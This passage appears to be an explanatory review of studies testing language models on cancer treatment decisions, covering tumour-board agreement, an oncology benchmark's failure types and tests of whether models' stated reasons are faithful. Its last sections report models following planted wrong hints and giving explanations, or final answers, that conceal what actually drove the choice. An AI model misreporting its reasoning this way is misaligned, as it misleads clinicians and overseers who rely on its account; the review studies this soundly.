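| *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* | 30, pancreas, stomach and bowel | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Fully followed the guideline in 70%, as did the board | None |
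| Popescu and colleagues | 27, lung | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok | Mean appropriateness 4.37 to 4.48 out of 5, against 4.52 for the treatment given | First reviewer flagged 6 of 108 model answers as potentially unsafe, second reviewer none |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the models, because each study counted something different. Agreement was also easier to reach in the melanoma study, because the board had recommended surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients (68%) and the sample prompt in the paper lists the operations that the patient had already undergone. In that study, the older ChatGPT-4o did about as well as ChatGPT-5 Thinking, with low ratings in 5.6% of judgements compared with 6.5%.

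### An agreement rate that a fixed answer could match

In the study by Jo and colleagues, the models chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, surgery for 25, and one of the other options for the remaining five. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would therefore have matched the board in 72.0% of cases.

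The researchers asked every question four times. In the first round, only GPT-4o beat the fixed answer, with 78 matches to 77. GPT-5.2 had 73, Gemini 3 Pro 72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 52. Averaged over all four rounds, only Gemini beat the fixed answer, by 72.4% to 72.0%. The other models averaged between 59% and 64%.

This doesn't mean that the models were as useless as the fixed answer, which would have denied an operation to all 25 patients for whom the board recommended one. A statistic called Cohen's kappa helps to separate the two. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a tool achieves:

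kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if the tool gave its answers in the same proportions but assigned them to patients at random. For the fixed answer, observed and chance agreement are both 72.0%, so kappa is zero. GPT-4o recommended several treatments, so its chance agreement was about 52%, and its observed agreement of 72.9% gives a kappa of 0.43. It distinguished between patients to some degree, although its observed agreement was almost identical to that from giving every patient the same answer. Claude's first answers had a kappa of 0.12.

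Jo and colleagues also report an F1 score for each treatment, which is high only if a model finds most of the patients for whom the board chose that treatment and rarely recommends it to others. For chemotherapy, the best model scored 0.836 and the fixed answer would have scored 0.837. For surgery, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 and the fixed answer would have scored zero. Nearly all the evidence that the models had learned something useful therefore comes from the surgical cases, where they were also least reliable.

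A hospital can do the same calculation for any study that reports how often the board chose each treatment. In the colorectal study, the board's most common decision was chemotherapy before or after surgery, which it chose for 126 of 300 patients. Always recommending it would have matched the board in 42% of cases, so Gemini's 85% is much stronger evidence of skill than the 72.9% for GPT-4o.

Comparing plans by broad category can also raise agreement. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 matched a board's general plan for 119 of 125 patients with pancreatic cancer (95%). A model of the same name reached only 68% agreement in South Korea. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as coarse, and they evaluated only the 125 of 269 cases with complete, structured files. Similarly, in *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications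 from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations*, surgeons and their tumour board differed on whether to aim for a cure in only 5 of 216 patients, even though the board often changed the treatment plan.

A model with good overall accuracy can also fail completely on one group of patients. The Munich study *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology* sorted patients into surgery, chemotherapy before surgery, and palliative treatment. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) report in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* that the model in that study was right in 78.6% of cases but identified none of the patients who should have had chemotherapy first.

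### Guideline text and ratings of harm

The colorectal study has the most detailed safety ratings of the five. Farzaliyeva and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal guidelines in every prompt. MedGemma, which Google trained specifically on medical material, received only the patient's details. Two senior members of the tumour board rated the advice without knowing which model had produced it. They judged 7 of Gemini's 300 recommendations harmful, compared with 37 or 44 of MedGemma's, depending on a setting that controls how random its output is.

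Much of the difference in agreement came from patients who needed no further treatment. The board recommended surveillance for 84 patients. At the less random setting, MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of them, and Gemini did so for 8. MedGemma recommended this chemotherapy in 93% of the cases in which the board did, but that is less impressive given that MedGemma recommended it for 185 patients and the board for 126.

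Including a guideline in the prompt may well make advice safer, but the study cannot prove it, because the two models differed in more than the guideline. The hospital's computers could not handle so long a text with MedGemma, so nobody tested the same model with and without it. The ratings also show that agreement with the board is a poor measure of safety. At the more random setting, MedGemma agreed with the board slightly more often, but the number of harmful recommendations did not fall.

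### Whether disagreement with a board is an error

All these figures rest on the assumption that the board's decision was right, or close to it. The German gastrointestinal study tested this assumption. A surgical oncologist worked out what the national guideline recommended for each of the 30 patients after surgery. Another specialist then compared GPT-5.4 Thinking's majority answer from three runs with that standard. The model and the board each followed the guideline fully in 21 cases.

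The model and the board each followed the guideline in 21 cases, 17 of which were the same. Only the model followed it in 4 cases, only the board in another 4, and neither in the remaining 5. If the researchers had used the board as the standard, some of the model's guideline-based answers would have counted as mistakes. In just one case, the model departed from the guideline on a major point, such as whether to give chemotherapy at all, while the board followed it.

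Many departures concerned decisions that the guideline leaves open. Of the 14 individual runs with a major departure, six recommended treatment after surgery where the guideline made it optional or allowed surveillance. The board may also have had good reasons for its own departures, such as a patient's frailty, that the written summary left out. A model given only that summary cannot take such reasons into account, and a researcher reading the same summary cannot tell whether the board did.

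Boards also disagree with one another. The 11 Dutch lung cancer boards in *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* reached only 57.3% agreement on the broad type of treatment for their 10 shared patients. The researchers had picked difficult patients, so agreement could be higher for ordinary cases. But on these 10 patients, a model that agreed with one of the boards on 6 would be doing about as well as another board.

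Specialists can help show whether a disagreement matters by judging each recommendation on its merits. The colorectal raters classed 32 of Gemini's recommendations as discordant with the board but only 7 of all 300 recommendations as harmful, so at least 25 of the discordant ones were not harmful in their view. The raters were members of the board whose decisions were the standard, which may have led them to judge the models more harshly.

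Popescu and colleagues went further and had the human decisions rated too. Two oncologists scored five recommendations for each of 27 patients, four from models and one describing the real treatment, without knowing which was which. The only recommendation both flagged as potentially unsafe was a patient's real treatment. One case proves little about doctors or models, but the researchers would have missed it if they had assumed the human decisions were correct.

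The blinding had weaknesses. The clinical notes did not list alternatives, missing information or the main concern, so a senior oncologist wrote those parts of the human recommendation after the models had answered. The first reviewer was also married to the paper's corresponding author, as the paper discloses. The second reviewer, who had no such tie, also found no clear difference between the models and the real treatments. Both reviewers gave nearly everything high scores, which left little room for the scores to show a difference.

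### What small studies at one hospital cannot show

A study of 27 patients is too small to establish safety. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one patient out of 50, there is a 58% chance that no such mistake will occur among 27 patients. Estimates of agreement are also imprecise. A model that matches the board in 21 of 30 cases has an observed agreement rate of 70%, but this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Even the colorectal study, with 300 patients, included only nine for whom the board recommended surgery or another procedure, and Gemini matched the board in three of those nine.

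Average agreement also depends on how many easy cases a hospital includes. In South Korea, all four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases, none of which were among the 31 with a plainly inoperable tumour. GPT-5.4 followed the German guideline for all ten patients with stage I cancer and for five of the ten with stage II. Asoglu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on the cases of 242 women with gynaecological cancers and found lower quality scores in advanced disease and in cases that involved genetic testing, fertility or new drugs. A hospital that refers only its difficult cases to the board can expect less agreement than the published averages.

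Results from one hospital also reflect that hospital's habits, as in Watson's concordance studies. In most of these studies, a researcher had already summarised the relevant facts. In daily use, a busy clinician would have to do that and might leave out something important.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested whether AI advice would change a board's decisions, which comparisons with past decisions cannot show. For each of 17 patients, the board made its decision as usual and then saw the advice of two small models running on local computers. One model named the board's first choice of treatment in only 6 cases and the other in only 7. Yet the board improved one recommendation because a model had pointed out a follow-up examination that nobody had carried out, a benefit that a measure of agreement would not count.

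### Tests of more recent models

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 72 cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. These models are among the most recent with published results on real cancer cases. In some versions of the test, a model could search the medical literature, divide the work among several copies of itself and have another copy fact-check the result.

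Each case had its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score was its net points divided by the maximum possible. For example, an answer that earned 24 of 40 possible points but lost 4 for an inappropriate suggestion would score 0.5. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.594, and the newest models from the three companies scored similarly. Search tools and extra copies improved some models' results and worsened others'.

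The 59% score measures how closely the advice matched the clinic's actual decisions, not how much of it was right. Gemini 3.5 Flash, itself one of the tested models, had written the criteria from those decisions, so an acceptable alternative could lose points. Li and colleagues also used a language model as the marker when they tested nine publicly downloadable models on 4,844 questions from recorded tumour boards. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the clinical content of the real specialist's answers. Critical error rates ranged from 5.6% to 43.5%. The major AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better on both tests.

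Almeida and colleagues also asked an oncologist to check every claim in ten answers from one of the best systems, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The oncologist found 75 errors. Fifteen were wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 were missing recommendations. Most of the others concerned the supporting reasons and references. The check took an average of 95 minutes per patient, more than five times as long as the median discussion in the tumour boards that Li and colleagues recorded.

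## Nine language models tested on 2,005 oncology decisions

Studies comparing a model with a tumour board usually record only whether their recommendations match. The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, published in August 2026, also records what kind of mistake a model made, such as recommending a drug before a necessary test result was available. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. The best model correctly answered 37.2% of the questions based on NCCN guidelines. This is much lower than most agreement rates in the tumour-board studies, but some of the difference comes from how the questions were written and marked.

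### What the models had to decide

Software generated 1,586 of the benchmark's 2,005 questions from 69 NCCN guidelines, as they stood in March 2026. A language model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, drafted the branches of each pathway from the guideline pages, and fixed rules turned the branches into questions. Each one describes a patient at a branching point and asks for the next step. The other 419 questions come from published case reports of metastatic or recurrent colorectal cancer and ask for a drug treatment.

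| Task | Questions | Example | Best score | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between permitted options | 920 | Stage III colon cancer after surgery: FOLFOX or CAPOX? | 49.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21.7% |
| Ask for the missing test result | 348 | Metastatic colorectal cancer, RAS and BRAF status unknown | 24.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 47.4% |
| Move the patient to another section of the guideline | 136 | Breast cancer that has spread to the brain | 14.0% (GPT-5.5) | 77.2% |
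| Choose the right pathway first | 110 | Liver cancer with cirrhosis: surgery, transplant or drugs? | 19.1% (GPT-5.5) | 64.5% |
| Ask for the evidence that decides between pathways | 69 | Melanoma in a lymph node: observation or immunotherapy? | 44.8% (MiniMax M2.7) | 34.8% |
| Match the treatment in a case report | 419 | Colorectal cancer that has returned after chemotherapy | 0.338 out of 1 for matching drugs (GLM-5.1) | 66.3% |

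Three more guideline questions have only one permitted option.

The missing test result matters because some drugs work only in certain tumours. A patient with metastatic colorectal cancer might be a candidate for cetuximab, an antibody that blocks the growth receptor EGFR, but the drug does not help if the tumour has a RAS mutation. If the case description leaves out the RAS result, the correct answer is to request it. A model that recommends cetuximab anyway is wrong, even if the tumour turns out to have no RAS mutation.

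A clinician has to choose the right treatment pathway before comparing drugs. For a patient with liver cancer and cirrhosis whose liver still works reasonably well, the stage of the disease determines whether surgery, a transplant or drug treatment is suitable. A model that starts by comparing drugs may do that well but leave out an operation that could cure the patient.

Zhang and colleagues present the largest group of questions, 920 in all, as choices between permitted treatments, but later count them among 1,337 guideline questions (84%) that require a request for more information before acting. The results support the second description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 requested more information in at least 91% of its answers and earned full marks on about 457 of the 920 questions, so a request must have been the correct answer to most of those 457.

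FOLFOX and CAPOX both contain oxaliplatin, and the guideline permits either one for stage III colon cancer. To get full marks on the benchmark, a model would probably have to ask how well the patient tolerates oxaliplatin, which other illnesses they have and how long they want treatment to last. A model that named one of the two regimens could be marked as acting too early, although many oncologists would consider its answer acceptable.

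### How the rules mark an answer

The models replied in a fixed format, with separate fields for the decision, the next step, the missing facts and the reasoning. A program repaired small formatting errors, checked whether the model had chosen correctly between acting and asking, and compared the content with the reference answer. It then marked the answer correct, partial or incorrect. No language model took part in the marking, so the same answer always receives the same mark. This is an advantage because *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that a model's apparent safety depended on which model or person did the scoring.

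Fixed scoring rules can be harsh. When the correct answer is a request for more facts, the program calculates an F1 score from the share of requested facts that are in the reference answer (precision) and the share of reference facts that the model requested (recall).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer lists RAS and BRAF, and a model asks for both, plus mismatch repair status, HER2, kidney function and general fitness. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 33% and its F1 score is 0.5, before an adjustment that gives common words less weight. An oncologist might well prefer the longer list. The cautious models asked for something in most of the questions with missing test results, but often not for exactly the facts on the list, which helps to explain why they scored at most 24.1% on those questions.

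When the correct answer is an action, the program compares the words in the model's answer with those in the reference answer and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. "Partial hepatectomy" and "surgical removal of part of the liver" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so this rule would not match them. The rule applies mainly to the 246 questions about moving a patient to another section or choosing a pathway, where the models also did worst.

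The program also labels wrong answers with what Zhang and colleagues call typed failures. These include acting when the correct answer was to stop, choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible, failing to request a decisive fact, stopping despite having enough information, choosing the wrong pathway and recommending a contraindicated drug.

The type of failure is more useful to a clinician than the score. One model might recommend cetuximab without a RAS result, another might respond with an irrelevant question, and a third might refuse to recommend the drug despite a result that permits it. All three would lose the mark, but the first answer could lead to weeks of useless treatment, the second would waste a little time, and the third would leave the oncologist to make the decision as usual.

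### The questions that no model solved

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline questions, at 37.2%. The next five models (GPT-5.5, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen 3.6-Plus, GLM-5 and its update GLM-5.1) scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, too close together to rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 27.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 15.8%.

All nine models answered 78 of the 2,005 questions correctly. For 845 questions (42.1%), no model gave a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this generation of models cannot handle a large share of clinical decisions, even when a hospital combines several models. Consulting all nine would have produced at least one correct answer to each of the remaining 57.9% of questions, but someone would still have had to work out which answer was correct.

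The share of unsolved questions falls from 42.1% to 35.7% without the case reports, where the reference answer is the treatment the patient received. Like a tumour board's decision, that treatment was not necessarily the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that case reports overrepresent unusual treatment, because journals are less interested in patients who received standard care. A model's failure to reproduce an unusual decision is weak evidence that its advice was bad. The marking is also strict. For example, capecitabine does not match fluorouracil, even though the body converts capecitabine into fluorouracil.

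All nine models received a "partial" mark on 481 of the 845 unsolved questions. Answers to the unsolved questions averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content, which suggests that most were not close to correct. However, the same matching rules produced those scores, so they cannot show whether the rules were too strict.

Two oncologists checked the marks on a sample of 225 answers and agreed with the program in 93.1% of their judgements. They could see the reference answer and the program's mark, which may have made them more likely to agree. They agreed with all nine "incorrect" marks in the sample, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the 42.1% figure is sound. But most of the unsolved questions received no mark worse than partial, and the disagreements were about whether an answer deserved partial or full credit. One oncologist rejected 2.7% of the partial marks and the other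 rejected 9.0%.

Even rare grading errors matter, because a question counts as unsolved only if all nine answers fall short. If the program wrongly withheld full credit from 3% of partial answers at random, 24% of questions with nine partial answers would include at least one that deserved full credit. The errors would probably cluster on the same questions, which would reduce the effect, but the 42.1% figure is still more likely to be too high than too low.

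The reference answers did fairly well when two other oncologists audited 80 of them, all from unsolved questions, without seeing any model's answer. Both could trace 76 of the 80 to the guideline. Both considered two answers wrong, and at least one considered three wrong. But only three of the 80 came from case reports, the source of a third of the unsolved questions. The reviewers could also call an answer "arguable", and they were not asked whether a different answer would have been equally good. The paper credits two of its co-authors with clinical adjudication, so the checks do not appear to have been fully independent.

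The weak results on choosing a pathway also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues see them as a failure to judge which part of a guideline applies before reasoning within it. However, the cautious models nearly always asked for more information, so they had little chance on questions whose correct answer was to move the patient elsewhere. Qwen 3.6-Plus scored zero on moving patients to another section. GPT-5.5 acted more readily and did best on both pathway tasks, but still scored below 20%. The models may have a real weakness here, but the benchmark cannot separate it from the effects of their habit of asking for more information and the strict word matching.

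No clinician took the test, so a specialist's likely score is unknown. The paper also doesn't describe giving the models the guideline text. A product that looks up the current guideline might do better, at least when the patient's record is complete. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the guideline with each of 7,458 invented cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct outcome in 75.4% of cases when it received all the facts at once and in 45.4% when it had to ask for them. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were 65.1% and 28.7%, although it also failed to complete about a fifth of the dialogues.

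### Acting before the information is complete

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on 20.6% and 20.9% of the guideline questions, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. A model acted too early if it acted when the correct answer was to stop, or if it chose a treatment before confirming eligibility. The figures probably include some harmless choices between two permitted regimens, so they do not mean that a fifth of the advice was dangerous. But all nine models answered the same questions under the same rules, and the difference between the two groups is large enough to take seriously.

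This difference does not show in the accuracy scores, which were statistically tied at 30.2% for GPT-5.5 and 31.5% for MiniMax M2.7. A clinician using GPT-5.5 would have more reason to check that the record contains every test result on which the recommended drug depends. With MiniMax, the more likely problem is a request for information that the clinician already has or does not need. The highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had the highest rate of recommending a drug that the reference answer ruled out, at 6.0% of the case reports.

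Models often act too early because they fill in the missing fact themselves. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify clinical questions that cannot yet be answered, 102 of 125 errors (82%) involved assuming a plausible value and drawing a firm conclusion from it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because training teaches models to continue a text but does little to make them detect what it leaves out. The paper cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models flagged that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with a complete history and in only 13.8% with a fifth of the information.

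A similar problem occurs when models have to request test results in cancer cases. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when genetic results relevant to the choice of treatment became available. Some asked for just one or two items before recommending a treatment.

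Many missing facts make no difference to the decision, so asking for all of them is unnecessary. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a system in which a language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code calculates the result for every possible value of the unknowns. If the decision is the same in all cases, the system does not ask. On 1,200 invented emergency patients, this achieved the same 99.4% accuracy as asking for every missing fact, with about half as many questions. Treating missing findings as normal reduced accuracy to 91.2% and underestimated the urgency for 8.5% of patients. The method worked on risk scores with fixed formulas, and cancer treatment is rarely that simple. But an oncologist can apply the same reasoning to the patient with stage III colon cancer, whose unknown mismatch repair status could change the choice of drugs. The advice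 should therefore wait until that status is known.

In 3.1% to 9.1% of the benchmark questions, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final answer did not adopt it. Zhang and colleagues found that this often happened when the guideline permitted several regimens or when the choice depended on several tumour markers. The output would mention the right option, then request more information or list several treatments side by side. This happened most often with Qwen 3.6-Plus and least often with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

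Zhang and colleagues regard these cases as failures to use knowledge the model already has. That may overestimate the model's knowledge, because a model that discusses four regimens will often mention the right one without any basis for preferring it. Still, a clinician who reads only the final line could miss a useful option.

### When an update makes a tool less safe

The benchmark included two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, released eight months apart. The newer one did worse on the guideline questions, and the breakdown of failures by type shows how its behaviour changed.

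| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions correct | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Acted when the correct answer was to stop | 56 | 158 |
| Chose a treatment before confirming eligibility | 48 | 173 |
| Stopped to ask for evidence | 155 | 4 |
| Correct on missing test results | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Correct on choosing a pathway | 0.9% | 10.0% |

The newer version did better at choosing a pathway and at moving patients to another section of the guideline, both of which require a model to commit to a decision. But the same tendency to commit lost it many more marks on questions where it should have asked for more information. Its score on the case reports hardly changed (0.197 against 0.198), so a hospital that tested only with case reports would not have detected these changes.

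Zhang and colleagues blame the difference between the two versions on tuning for "agentic" work, in which a model completes tasks with little back-and-forth. This is plausible, but they examined only the models' outputs, and many other things may have changed between versions.

OpenAI's models show a similar mix of gains and losses in general medicine. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models question a simulated patient, order examinations and make a diagnosis. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correct diagnoses rose from 80.2% to 86.2%, and the share of essential topics the model asked about rose from 73.5% to 90.8%. But the share of cases in which the model carried out every required examination and action fell from 53.2% to 36.6%. A hospital that judged the update only by its diagnoses would have missed this decline, so it would need to repeat its own safety tests before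 switching versions.

### Results for newer models

The benchmark's published results include no models released after April 2026, but related tests include some newer ones. In *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of 333 cases correctly and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, but they met all the requirements in only 29.4% and 24.3% of cases, respectively. Omitting a single required question or examination meant failing the case.

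A newer model is not always the better choice for cancer care. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, a different research team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the upper throat. GPT-5.1 made the best decisions overall, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model from a later series. The models' mistakes tended to be wrong decisions when staging the cancer and omissions during the initial work-up and follow-up. All 30 models made worse decisions when given broad, open-ended requests. Detailed checklists led to better decisions, but the answers then contained more claims that the record did not support and broke more safety rules.

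Newer models also differ in when they ask for information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three of them on 50 invented patients, presenting each patient four times, with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When they had all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2%. A model's request for another test therefore doesn't necessarily reflect careful judgement.

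*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, including some questions that the records could not settle. On those, Claude Opus 5 gave a definite answer 32.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 31.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 21.3%, though it was one of the two models that had so often acted too early on the oncology questions. The comparison may favor Gemini, because it was one of three models whose combined verdicts served as the reference. The models could also search the record in this test, and a model's caution in one task may not carry over to another.

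One case concerned the cause of confusion in a patient with cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen. Infection of the fluid was a possible cause, but the record contained no test for it, so the correct answer was that the data were insufficient. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven stated that infection had been ruled out. Only GPT-5.6 Sol noted that a likely cause still needed investigation, but it then gave a definite "no". The three systems that gave the correct answer met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

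## Whether a language model's stated reasons and citations can be trusted

A language model will nearly always give reasons when a clinician asks for them, but the clinician cannot tell from the text alone whether those reasons are faithful, meaning that they name what actually drove the output. The oncology benchmark gave one reason for doubt, since a model's reasoning sometimes named the right next step but its final answer omitted it. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the case and seeing what happens to the answer.

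### Removing a cited fact

In a removal test, the model answers a question and lists the facts behind its answer. A researcher deletes one of these facts from the case, asks again and notes whether the answer changes. The researcher then restores the fact and repeats the step with the next one.

faithfulness score = cited facts whose removal changes the answer / all cited facts

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) discusses an exam question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose "low parathyroid hormone" as the most likely finding and cited five concepts: the abnormal features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder that can cause all these problems) and an underactive parathyroid gland. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting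 the abnormal features did not. By the paper's count, three of the five deletions changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60.

This example also shows a weakness in the test. The case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own diagnosis, nor an underactive parathyroid, another name for the answer it chose. Deleting words that are not in the case should have no effect, yet the paper counts both concepts as having driven the answer. The model also changed its answer for one of three versions of the case that the researchers had only reworded. Some of the changes that the paper attributed to missing facts may therefore have been random.

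Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (the figures for individual models average 25%). They also asked each question ten times. The more consistently a model gave the same answer, the lower its faithfulness score tended to be (correlation −0.47). Correct answers had lower faithfulness scores than incorrect ones (0.21 versus 0.40). They conclude that a model can repeatedly reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in clinical language.

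### Why the score can mislead in both directions

Suppose the record of the patient with colon cancer gives the stage as III, includes the code T3 N1 M0 and describes a tumour that has spread to 3 of 18 lymph nodes but not to other organs. Each entry is enough to establish the stage. If a researcher deletes any one of them, the other two still support the same chemotherapy, so each entry would score zero even if the model had used all three.

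Easy exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, which alone should produce low scores. The results fit that explanation, with MiniMax-M2.5 scoring 0.035 on the 102 easiest questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. Bolla and colleagues suspect shortcuts on the easy questions, but a model that used every clue properly could show the same pattern.

Removing several facts together helps with this problem. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a method that deletes evidence over several rounds until none remains. If the colon cancer recommendation stayed the same when one staging entry was removed but changed when all three were removed, the entries were redundant, and the explanation that cited them could still be faithful. If it stayed the same with all three removed, the model probably had another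 basis for it.

Random variation pushes the score the other way. If a model's answers often vary when a question is repeated, they will also vary after a deletion, whether or not the deleted fact mattered. The test therefore needs a control in which the researcher repeats the question unchanged. Bolla and colleagues did not subtract such a control from their score, but their other measurements allow a rough comparison.

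| Model | Answers that differed when asked again | Answers that changed after rewording | Answers that changed after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

OpenBioLLM was the least stable model. Its answer consistency was 0.73, so about 27% of its answers differed from its usual answer even when nothing was removed. Its faithfulness score of 0.28 is close to that rate, so if both tests used the same randomness setting, deleting the cited concepts may have had no effect. MedGemma's score was lower, at 0.23, but it is better evidence that the cited concepts mattered, because MedGemma's answers rarely changed when nothing was removed.

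The same problem affects the link between consistency and low faithfulness, because unstable answers automatically raise the faithfulness score and wrong answers are often unstable. The study therefore gives good grounds for not treating a repeated answer as proof of faithful reasons, but it does not show that consistent models give worse reasons than inconsistent ones. Redundant facts make the 23.3% figure too low and random changes make it too high, and nobody has measured by how much, so some of the other 76.7% of cited concepts may also have influenced the answers.

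### Tests with better controls

Without a control, a model's sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases and found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. The researchers recommend comparing each deliberate change with a harmless rewording of about the same length. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the style of writing. The method can still detect bias, as it did for gender in a separate task about people's occupations.

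The removal test also misses facts that influenced the answer but do not appear in the explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of error. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question, so they could detect a shift in the model's preferences even when its most common answer stayed the same. For every fact in the case, they measured how much removing it shifted the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements, so it is high when the facts that most influence the answers are also the ones the explanations mention most often.

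On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty was large (Claude's score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59), and all three models are now old. In one case, about a 19-year-old who had collapsed and refused food, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never included it. They almost always included her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect.

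An omission like this could matter more to an oncologist than a superfluous reason. If a model recommended milder chemotherapy because the patient was 78 but cited only the tumour's stage, the oncologist would not know to object that this patient is unusually fit. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that even this method has trouble with facts that tend to occur together, so it does not fully solve the problem of redundant entries.

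Planting a hint in the question avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher already knows what changed the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Without hints, all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly. Random variation cannot explain a change this large. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while those of the other two models almost never did.

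Following an explicit hint may be reasonable, since the person asking may know the answer, but the model's explanation then misleadingly presents the choice as a conclusion from the medical facts. Similarly, if an oncologist writes "I am planning to give FOLFOX, do you agree?", the model might agree because the oncologist proposed the regimen, yet justify it by the cancer's stage and the patient's age. The experiment used exam questions and blunt hints, so the size of the effect in ordinary clinical use is unknown.

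Afolabi and colleagues also removed stated reasoning steps, and about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They describe this as a lower limit on the steps' influence, because they removed only one step at a time. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and regard this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But there were few wrong answers to correct, so the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, and overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. The higher rate could simply mean that the models were less sure of their wrong answers.

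### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models produce a long working text before the final answer, and some products hide it from the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two texts after planting hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its working texts but in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its working texts and 5.3% of its final answers. A clinician who can see only the final answer could miss an influence that the working text would reveal.

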